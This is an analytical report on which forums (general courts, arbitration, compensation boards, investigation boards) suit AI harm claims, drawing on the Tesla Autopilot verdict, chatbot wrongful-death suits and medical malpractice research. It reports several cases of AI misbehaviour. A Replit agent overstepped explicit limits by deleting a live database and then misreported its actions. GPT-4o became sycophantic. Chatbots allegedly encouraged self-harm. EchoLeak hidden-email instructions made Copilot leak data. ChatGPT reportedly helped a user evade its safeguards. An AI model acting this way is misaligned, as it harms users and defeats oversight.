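# Specialized Tribunals and General Courts for Resolving AI Harms

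## What a forum for AI harms has to do

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, a forum has to decide whether the injured person gets money, whether anyone did wrong, and what should change. The forum can be a general court, which hears all kinds of cases before a judge or jury with no technical training, or a specialized tribunal, which decides one kind of dispute, usually with expert members and a simpler procedure. Private arbitrators, compensation boards and accident investigators are also forums that do parts of this work. Lawmakers created most of these forums for other kinds of injury, and how well each would handle AI is an open question.

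Scott Winters, then a pastor in Florida, is the kind of person who might need such a forum. In 2025 he described recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which was running the GPT-4o model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the chatbot told him that his condition was not yet serious and that he should stay "recliner-bound" until he had had at least 8 to 10 more episodes. On 13 July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. A year later he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

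Winters chose a general court, but other kinds of forum could in principle take a case like his. In arbitration, the parties agree, often in the small print of a contract, to have a private decision-maker settle the dispute instead of a judge. A no-fault scheme is a fund or insurance that pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. An investigation board is a public body that establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes, but does not decide who must pay.

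These forums divide up four tasks: paying the injured, finding fault, finding causes, and passing lessons to the developers who could prevent a repeat.

| Forum | Pays the injured | Finds fault | Finds causes | Passes lessons to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General court | If the claim succeeds or settles | Yes | As far as the claim requires | Through damages, court orders and public rulings |
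| Arbitration panel | If the claim succeeds or settles | Yes | As far as the claim requires | Through awards, which are often private |
| No-fault scheme | Yes, for injuries it covers | No | Only the link between the covered activity and the injury | Through premiums, where these follow a firm's own claims record |
| Investigation board | No | No | Yes | Through published recommendations |

A specialized tribunal can combine these tasks however its founding law provides. Winters has asked a single general court to do most of them. ARY News reported that he wants damages, an order requiring the chatbot to end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help, and a pause in the rollout of OpenAI's health product until outsiders have audited its safety.

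### Fault and cause

A causal finding is a conclusion about what led to a harm, whether or not anyone did wrong. A fault finding is a conclusion that someone caused the harm by failing to take the care the law required. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, one of Winters's doctors allegedly said that immobility from resting in the recliner caused the embolism. If the doctor was right, that establishes a cause, but not whether OpenAI designed its product defectively, as Winters alleges.

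An accident at Replit, a software company, shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. A user had repeatedly told Replit's coding agent, an AI program that runs commands on its own, to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran commands that deleted the user's live database. Nobody had attacked the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists the conditions: a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to need a change to the database, and credentials that gave the agent access to the live system. An engineer wants the whole list, because withholding the credentials would have prevented the deletion whatever commands the model issued. A court deciding a negligence claim has to determine which condition somebody had a duty to remove.

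When a system learns its behaviour from data, the harm it causes is often not obviously anyone's fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that several training changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem when combined. An investigator could stop at that explanation, but a court would also have to ask whether a reasonable company would have tested the changes together before release. A developer can also be at fault without causing the harm. If it skipped its safety tests, it would still not be liable in negligence to a patient whose clots would have formed and gone untreated anyway.

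The law attaches liability to a cause mainly through negligence and strict liability. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless by showing what the defendant should have done differently. Strict liability covers harm caused by a product or activity and requires no proof of carelessness. Claimants often plead both. In Edelson's *Complaint* (2026), for example, a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe pleads negligence as well as strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts adopted strict liability for defective products from the middle of the twentieth century because injured people had such trouble proving a manufacturer's carelessness. It also argues that AI's complexity can obscure the facts of any negligence so thoroughly that a claimant with a good case still loses.

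A claimant who can't produce enough evidence loses because of the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side must prove a point. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, it must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Claimants gather much of their evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Many cases never reach a decision because the parties settle, meaning they agree to end the dispute, usually for money and without any finding of fault or cause.

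### Why AI harms are hard to prove

AI makes each step of that process harder, starting with establishing what the system said. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital paranoid and soon began hallucinating. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months eating sodium bromide in place of table salt, and his blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. His doctors had no access to his chat log. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, with no specific health warning. This is decent evidence that the model could produce such advice, but it cannot show what the patient read, since each answer is unique and depends on what the user typed before.

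Re-running the system is also weak evidence of what happened when the system is an agent. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, on a virtual computer and copied the disk after each action to see what traces it left. They concluded that identical inputs can leave different traces, because the model helps choose which tools to use. The agent's own account is not a safe substitute. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* measures harm from the state of the computer system because agents' reports of their actions can be false, as the Replit agent's were.

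This gets worse with time because developers update their models. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agents' activity, starts from the problem that a model's weights (its learned parameters) and the routing of requests between models change without notice. An engineer who tries to replay a failure the next day may find that the system that failed no longer exists. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, five months before Winters filed his suit. An expert witness who wanted to put his questions to the same model would presumably need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order, and OpenAI would need to have kept a copy.

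It can also be unclear whom to sue. One company may train a model, a second build a product on it, and a third deploy that product to customers who alter its settings. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that product liability traditionally depends on a defect that was present when the product left its manufacturer. It argues that if a later firm removes the model's safety guardrails, the developer's share of liability should shrink and that of the downstream firm or user should grow. That seems fair, but it requires somebody to establish who changed what, and when.

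A defendant usually holds the records that could prove an AI harm claim. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a conflict of interest in which the developer or deployer most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence. It proposes using tools that courts already have. A judge can penalise a party for destroying evidence, let the jury assume that a missing log would have hurt the party that should have kept it, or shift the burden of proof. These tools help only claimants who reach a judge, and routine deletion may destroy the records before then. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic by default stored its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Winters sued more than a year after his embolism. His complaint quotes the chatbot's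 messages, so he has at least part of the conversation, but he would need discovery to get the hidden instructions, the version history and the internal tests.

This imbalance is partly a design choice. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, and Gruber and Hilgert found full transcripts there, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools. In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Speed is therefore a weak reason not to keep logs, though storage costs and users' privacy remain real objections.

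### The evidence an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues set out what a proper inquiry into an agent's failure would require. They borrow from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and sort the causes into system factors (training, hidden instructions, surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and cognitive errors, a label for visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. Testing those possibilities takes three kinds of evidence:

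- Activity logs, which record the inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, with reasoning traces and timestamps.
- System documentation and access, including the exact version, a log of changes, the training methods and, in serious cases, the ability to run the same model again.
- Tool information, meaning which tools the agent could use, what it did with them, what came back and what errors occurred.

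They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model misclassified them as a genuine request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures might need different repairs. Even a complete file has gaps, since a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Most public records of AI failures contain far less, because the main incident databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, which include almost none of the three kinds of evidence.

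### What has followed recorded harms

*What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of what happens after an AI harm. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents. (An AI incident is roughly an event in which an AI system caused harm, though legal definitions differ.) The researchers drew up a list of ten possible responses from a sample of 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to label every entry.

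| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 16.6% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |

The 357 investigations (33.68% of incidents) include journalists' inquiries (77 incidents) and companies' reviews of themselves (72). Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents, about a fifth of the total. The model's label for investigations matched human coders' on 16 of the 20 incidents checked, but that sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. The entries come largely from news coverage, so they overrepresent prominent cases and miss private settlements and unannounced repairs. Few of the lawsuits had ended when the study closed, so compensation may rise.

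A larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It used another language model to label 9,705 entries from three repositories. Among entries that reported any response, 30% to 43% included an investigation, depending on the repository. Among all entries, the share was 23%. Some incidents appear in more than one repository, and the labels are based on press reports, so they don't show whether anyone followed through.

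Neither count shows whether developers learned anything from an investigation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for signs of such learning in a third set, of 962 incidents, and found only 48 with a tagged public response from a developer, deployer or other responsible party. They note that news reports seldom contain enough technical detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake. The exception they give is a fatal crash of an automated car. Official investigators had published their reports on it, which allowed one researcher to identify 24 distinct sources of risk.

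### Three questions, and some invented numbers

Three questions matter for any forum that handles AI harms: how it gets its evidence, what the people who build the systems pay and learn as a result of its decisions, and how often it rejects valid claims or accepts unfounded ones. Researchers have measured both kinds of error for courts in medical cases.

The third question has a simple arithmetic for money. Take a developer that really was at fault:

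*share of the harm's cost that reaches the developer = share of victims who claim × chance that the forum finds fault × share of the loss awarded*

The numbers below are invented. Forum A is accurate and generous, but slow and expensive to use. Forum B is quick and cheap, but it misses fault more often and awards only half of each loss.

| Invented example | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who claim | 5% | 60% |
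| Chance that the forum finds fault | 90% | 60% |
| Share of the loss awarded | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the cost that reaches the developer | 4.5% | 18% |

Suppose 1,000 people each lose $10,000. In Forum A, 50 of them file claims, 45 win in full, and the developer pays $450,000. In Forum B, 600 file claims, 360 win $5,000 each, and the developer pays $1.8 million. If a $1 million precaution would have prevented every injury, a developer that considers only its own costs would take it under Forum B but not under Forum A. Even if Forum A decided every claim correctly, the developer would pay only $500,000. At its existing accuracy, Forum A would make the precaution worthwhile only if more than one victim in nine filed a claim.

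Accuracy still matters, because the formula leaves out careful developers. If Forum B also wrongly found fault in 30% of claims against them, a careful developer would pay 9 cents for each dollar of harm and a careless one 18. The reward for care would then be 9 cents per dollar, half of what it first appeared to be but still double the most that Forum A can offer.

Nobody has good figures for the first term in the case of AI. Xiao and colleagues found that 16.6% of incidents led to legal action, but they counted only publicised incidents, so the figure is a poor guide to how many injured people claim. The formula also ignores legal fees, bad publicity and insurance. Insurance can spread the cost so widely that a careless firm pays little more than its careful competitors. The formula also doesn't measure what a developer learns from claims. A developer that settles a hundred claims knows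 what they cost but may not know which change to its model produced them.

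## Lawsuits in general courts: the Tesla Autopilot verdict and the chatbot death cases

Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of suits like Scott Winters's against OpenAI in North American general courts, but juries have decided very few claims over AI harms. The best-known of these is *Benavides v. Tesla*, over a 2019 death in Florida. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by defence lawyers, describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The suits over deaths linked to chatbots and those filed by state governments are more recent.

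| Case | Court | Main allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Federal, Miami | Defective design of Autopilot and inadequate warnings | Verdict against Tesla in August 2025; appeal pending |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Florida | Defective design of a chatbot app used by a 14-year-old | Confidential settlement, reported in January 2026 |
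| *Raine v. OpenAI* | State, San Francisco | Defective design of ChatGPT and inadequate warnings | Pending, coordinated with similar suits |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | A state court in each | False claims that ChatGPT was safe | Pending; filed in June and October 2026 |

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

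Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee settled with them separately. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom for summary judgment, a ruling that one side's evidence is too weak to need a trial. She let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that she considered how Tesla had marketed the system as well as how it worked. One of her examples was a 2016 video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer testified that the video was staged, in a separate lawsuit over a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California.

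Nobody at the trial disputed that McGee had been careless. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash, because his foot on the accelerator overrode the automatic speed control and no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. The plaintiffs called Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who criticised Tesla for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Both McGee and the car could have been causes, since the crash needed a distracted driver and a car that let him stay distracted. To decide whether Tesla was at fault, the jurors had to decide whether it was obliged to build or describe the car differently.

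### How the plaintiffs got the crash data

The plaintiffs nearly failed to obtain the most useful evidence, a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. Their lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered the file from a copy of the car's computer memory, and Tesla then found the snapshot on its own servers. Tesla's lawyer told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

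The recovered file gave both sides a record of what the software had detected on the road ahead, including the parked SUV, which is much better evidence than a driver's memory. The plaintiffs had a right to Tesla's documents through discovery, but that right was of little use while Tesla maintained that it had no such file. They got it because they still had the car's computer and could pay someone to search it. A family suing over a chatbot usually has no such computer to search, since the model ran on the company's machines.

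### What the verdict does and doesn't explain

The jury had to decide whether Tesla was legally responsible for the crash, how to divide responsibility between Tesla and McGee, how much the losses were worth, and whether to add punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. On 1 August 2025 it assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla does not have to pay McGee's 67% share of the compensation, so the $42.6 million implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

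A percentage like this measures blame, not physical causation, so a safety analysis should not treat Autopilot as a third of the cause of the crash. A verdict also comes without reasons. An engineer reading the figures can't tell whether the jurors objected most to weak checks on the driver's attention, the car allowing Autopilot on that road, the missing warning or the marketing, and each would need a different fix. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors in closing that the name Autopilot itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people. If that argument persuaded them, the cheapest way to comply would be to change the name, which would not help a driver who has dropped his phone.

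Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. This gives limited reassurance that the verdict was accurate. A judge reviewing a verdict asks whether reasonable jurors could have reached it, and in a close case they could also have reached the opposite one.

### The appeal

Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. On its page about the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to product liability law "imposing duty to adopt non-standard automotive features". This issue has the widest consequences for AI. If a design can be defective only when it falls short of what competitors already sell, the first companies into a new technology face little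 risk, because no standard exists yet. If juries can go beyond industry practice, a developer can follow every custom of its trade and still lose.

The punitive award is easier to challenge. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for business interests, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), which cites the car news site Electrek. That limit would help Tesla only if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million. If the court used the full compensation, the cap would be about $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

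Gadget Review reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before trial, about a quarter of what it now owes. Accepting it would have avoided both the verdict and the appeal.

### Whether a chatbot app is a product

In the chatbot cases, the first dispute was whether product liability law applied, because strict liability covers products and courts had often treated software as a service and words as speech. The question arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. That October, she sued the company, its founders and Google. Her lawyers later described the case as the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company in the United States.

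In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US constitution. She also allowed the product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The distinction is sensible but will be hard to apply. Failing to check a user's age is clearly a defect in the app, but a character's tenderness towards a lonely teenager, which a jury would most want to judge, is partly a design choice and partly the words themselves.

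Garcia's case did not reach a jury. News organisations reported in January 2026 that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling therefore remains an early decision by one trial judge. No appeals court has reviewed it, and other courts can follow it or ignore it.

### *Raine* and the cases behind it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including strict liability and negligence, each for both design and failure to warn. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also object to ChatGPT's design, arguing that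 OpenAI could block conversations automatically and did so when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to when users talked about self-harm. The parents can therefore cite automatic blocking as a specific precaution in their negligence claims.

OpenAI denies liability. In a November 2025 court filing, it stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed misuse of the product. The same logs can support both sides' accounts, so they won't settle the question of causation. California law generally asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and courts have traditionally been slow to find that one party caused another's suicide. The same difficulty arises in a newer case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son,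 Mathias, died in Lebanon, counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows what Mathias was reading and discussing, but not what he would have done without ChatGPT.

The Raines sued early but had to wait while the court grouped their case with others. Seven other plaintiffs or families asked for one judge to handle the California cases together, arguing that the cases would involve terabytes of data and "a paucity of appellate authority". OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court granted it in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) of 3 February, which covered 12 cases and suspended all of them until a judge took over. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as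 Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs.

Coordination matters for the design of forums because it can give a judge of a general court specialized knowledge. If Schulman handles dozens of disputes about one chatbot, he will probably learn more about it than most judges could. But the coordination doesn't cover federal courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns ChatGPT's part in her death, and a federal case concerns its part in his. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case for the state one, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts may now reach different conclusions about how ChatGPT affected Soelberg.

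When a user harms strangers, the dispute shifts to what the company could foresee. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's arguments that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That defence looks harder to make in the suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families allege OpenAI did not alert the authorities even though the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

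### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the eight complaints and found long identical passages written by shared lawyers. The states' main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and their second is that it collected children's data without proper consent. They also object to AI agents that have broken into other companies' computers, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents.

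The hardest part of the private cases is causation: the Raines must connect ChatGPT to one boy's death. A state suing over deception can avoid this by focusing on what the company knew and what it told the public, using the deaths as evidence that the danger was real. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and court orders. Penalties counted by violation can add up to a large sum even when each person's loss is small. The October complaints include poor tax advice among the harms, and few lawyers would take a single customer's case over that.

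OpenAI replies that its protections for young users, which include parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to the user's age, are ahead of much of the industry's, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general suing are Republicans. By comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. But a coalition of 42 attorneys general also opened an investigation into OpenAI in June 2026, and New York served a subpoena, a legal demand for records, covering advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026).

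### What became public, and what didn't

Before the Florida trial no regulator had published the collision snapshot, and only a plaintiff's questioning under oath established that Tesla had staged its video. The newest example comes from the suits that victims, families and the government of British Columbia have brought over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had fought to keep them secret. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. Once the logs are public, other developers and researchers can check that account and test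 whether their own systems fail in the same way.

Discovery does not by itself make a company's internal records public. Companies usually hand them over under a protective order that bars the other side from sharing them, so the public sees only what appears in a court filing or at trial. If the case settles before trial, the remaining records generally stay private. After the settlement in *Garcia*, the public doesn't know how much the companies paid, whether they promised any changes, or what their internal records showed about the risk to teenagers. Tesla likewise settled the Mountain View suit in 2024, just before trial and on undisclosed terms.

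Such a settlement may still deter the company that pays, but competitors learn almost nothing from it. Bereaved parents have good reasons to accept, since they get money sooner and avoid the risk of losing, and nobody should expect them to refuse for the sake of the public record. Public officials can insist on more openness. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes the settlement that Meta reached with nearly every state in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. The public knows that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and promised stronger child-safety measures.

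### Did the products change because of the suits?

Companies have changed their products since these suits began, but the dates alone prove little.

| Change | What came before it | Evidence of a link to litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla strengthened Autopilot's driver-attention alerts, December 2023 | The *Benavides* suit, and a federal safety investigation | Weak: the change was a recall that followed the investigation |
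| OpenAI introduced parental controls, September 2025 | The *Raine* suit, a month earlier | Sequence in time |
| Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | The *Garcia* suit, 13 months earlier | Sequence in time; the company cited news reports and regulators' questions |
| OpenAI kept an alleged stalker's account blocked, April 2026 | A suit by his former girlfriend, days earlier | Documented: a court order required it |
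| OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Private suits, Florida's suit and the 42-state investigation | Sequence in time |
| Meta agreed to child-safety measures, August 2026 | Suits by nearly every state | Documented: the settlement required them |

The parental controls are the most suggestive example. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and the controls arrived within five weeks. It is hard to believe that the suit had no effect. But safeguards take time to plan, so some of the work had probably begun already, and press coverage alone might have had the same effect. Lawmakers and federal regulators were also paying attention to chatbots and children that autumn. A researcher would need internal documents, such as those produced in discovery, to separate these influences.

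The Tesla case is evidence against the courts' deterrent effect. Tesla changed its driver monitoring before the verdict, so the verdict can't have caused the change, and a regulator was pressing the company at the time. The pattern is similar for its marketing, since the threat Tesla faced early in 2026 was a regulatory halt to its sales in California. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), on that state's suit against Character Technologies, offers some looser evidence of deterrence. It notes that some companies have begun to change their practices to prepare for possible investigations. Deterrence is plausible here, but such changes might make a product safer or only improve its paperwork.

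Changes to a chatbot also don't always improve it. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group for children's media, reported in October 2026 that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they worked.

### The case against courts, and the reply

The most obvious objection to general courts is delay. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and the appeal was still open 16 months after that. By then Tesla had revised the software many times and no longer sold the system the jury condemned in the same form. The mismatch is worse for chatbots, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o within a year of the Raines' suit. Courts take years to decide fault, but they can order a specific precaution quickly. In the stalking case in the table, a woman sued in April 2026 because she feared that her ex-boyfriend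 would return to ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that within about a week Judge Harold Kahn had held an emergency hearing and ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May.

Who gets that far depends on cost. Injury lawyers in the United States commonly take a share of the winnings instead of a fee, which lets people without money sue but gives lawyers a strong reason to choose cases with large damages. The chatbot suits fit this pattern, as they involve deaths, psychosis and shootings. A handful of organisations bring many of them. Bernard and Hendrix count about a dozen complaints that Tech Justice Law and its partners brought against OpenAI in California before the four it filed in October. Courts resemble Forum A in the invented example, because the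 sums can be enormous but probably only a tiny share of people with ordinary losses claim. Courts reach those smaller harms mainly through the states' suits.

Critics also doubt that lay jurors can judge a neural network's design. The Tesla verdict gives some support to both sides. The jurors had to choose between rival experts on a technical question, and they then awarded punitive damages that three states and several business groups consider unlawful. But they also saw the crash data and heard from the driver, who had been looking for his phone. They assigned him two-thirds of the blame, which doesn't suggest mere hostility to a large company. One verdict can't show how often juries err in either direction.

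Precedent is also scarce. Until appeals courts rule, developers can't know whether a chatbot app counts as a product in every state, or whether they must warn the police about a user. Settlements prolong the wait because settled cases aren't appealed. The nine state suits may produce nine different answers. Some variation is useful because a bad ruling in one state does limited damage, but a company that offers one product nationwide will probably have to design it for the strictest court.

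The first reply is that courts can compel evidence. A state can do the same by subpoena without a trial, but an injured person can't serve a subpoena just because they have a grievance. For most people, a lawsuit is the only way to make a developer disclose its files, and a contract that requires private arbitration may prevent them from suing.

The second part of the reply is independence, as Florida illustrates. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Five weeks later, his office asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the Tesla verdict, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Both positions may be sincere. But the Tampa Bay Times found that about three weeks before the Tesla brief, his fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to a lobbying firm that works for Tesla. The firm has many other clients,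 and nobody has shown that the gift had anything to do with the brief. Still, the Benavides family did not need an elected official to take up their case, because they could bring it before a federal judge with life tenure and a jury with no stake in it.

Courts can also apply existing law. Product liability and consumer protection statutes are much older than chatbots, so the Raines and Iowa could sue without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI act. Legislators could remove this advantage by changing those laws. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again next session, according to Electrek.

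## Medical injury: courts and compensation boards compared

Nobody has an independent assessment against which to check the Tesla verdict, but medicine comes closer to having one. Studies in the United States have had doctors review injured patients' files and judge the care, then compared those judgments with the decisions of insurers and juries. Several other countries have moved most medical injury claims from general courts to compensation boards, so the two systems can be compared.

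### Most injured patients never claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study, reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), began with a random sample of 31,429 patients who left hospitals in New York State in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the files for warning signs. Two doctors then independently read 7,743 files that showed at least one, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. They looked for adverse events, meaning injuries that came from the treatment rather than the disease and that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled on discharge. They counted an event as negligent if the care fell below the standard expected of doctors in that community. About 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and 1% involved a negligent one, which means roughly 27,000 negligent injuries across the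 state that year.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched these patients with New York's records of malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients whose injuries the reviewers blamed on negligence, eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%. The interval is wide because only eight patients filed, but even at its upper end, nearly 97% of patients injured by negligence did not file a claim.

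The researchers suggest several reasons. Some patients have insurance that covers their costs, some think their injury is too minor to pursue, and lawyers usually accept only cases likely to bring a large award. Many patients may also not recognise negligent care. This problem would presumably be worse with AI, since patients may not know that software read their scan.

Advocates of limits on lawsuits have often cited the same study as evidence that most claims are baseless, because 39 of the 47 claims that Localio and colleagues matched to a hospital stay came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury. Localio and colleagues warned against that reading. Screeners had screened out 12 of the 39 files, so no doctor reviewed them, and five of those 12 patients alleged a missed diagnosis at an earlier outpatient visit, which a hospital file might not show. In other cases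 one reviewer saw negligence and the other didn't. Tom Baker's *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005) argues that the study gives far stronger evidence of how few people claim than of whether their claims are valid. It quotes the original report's calculation that treating 17 doubtful claims as negligent would raise the share of claims with negligence from 17% to about 50%.

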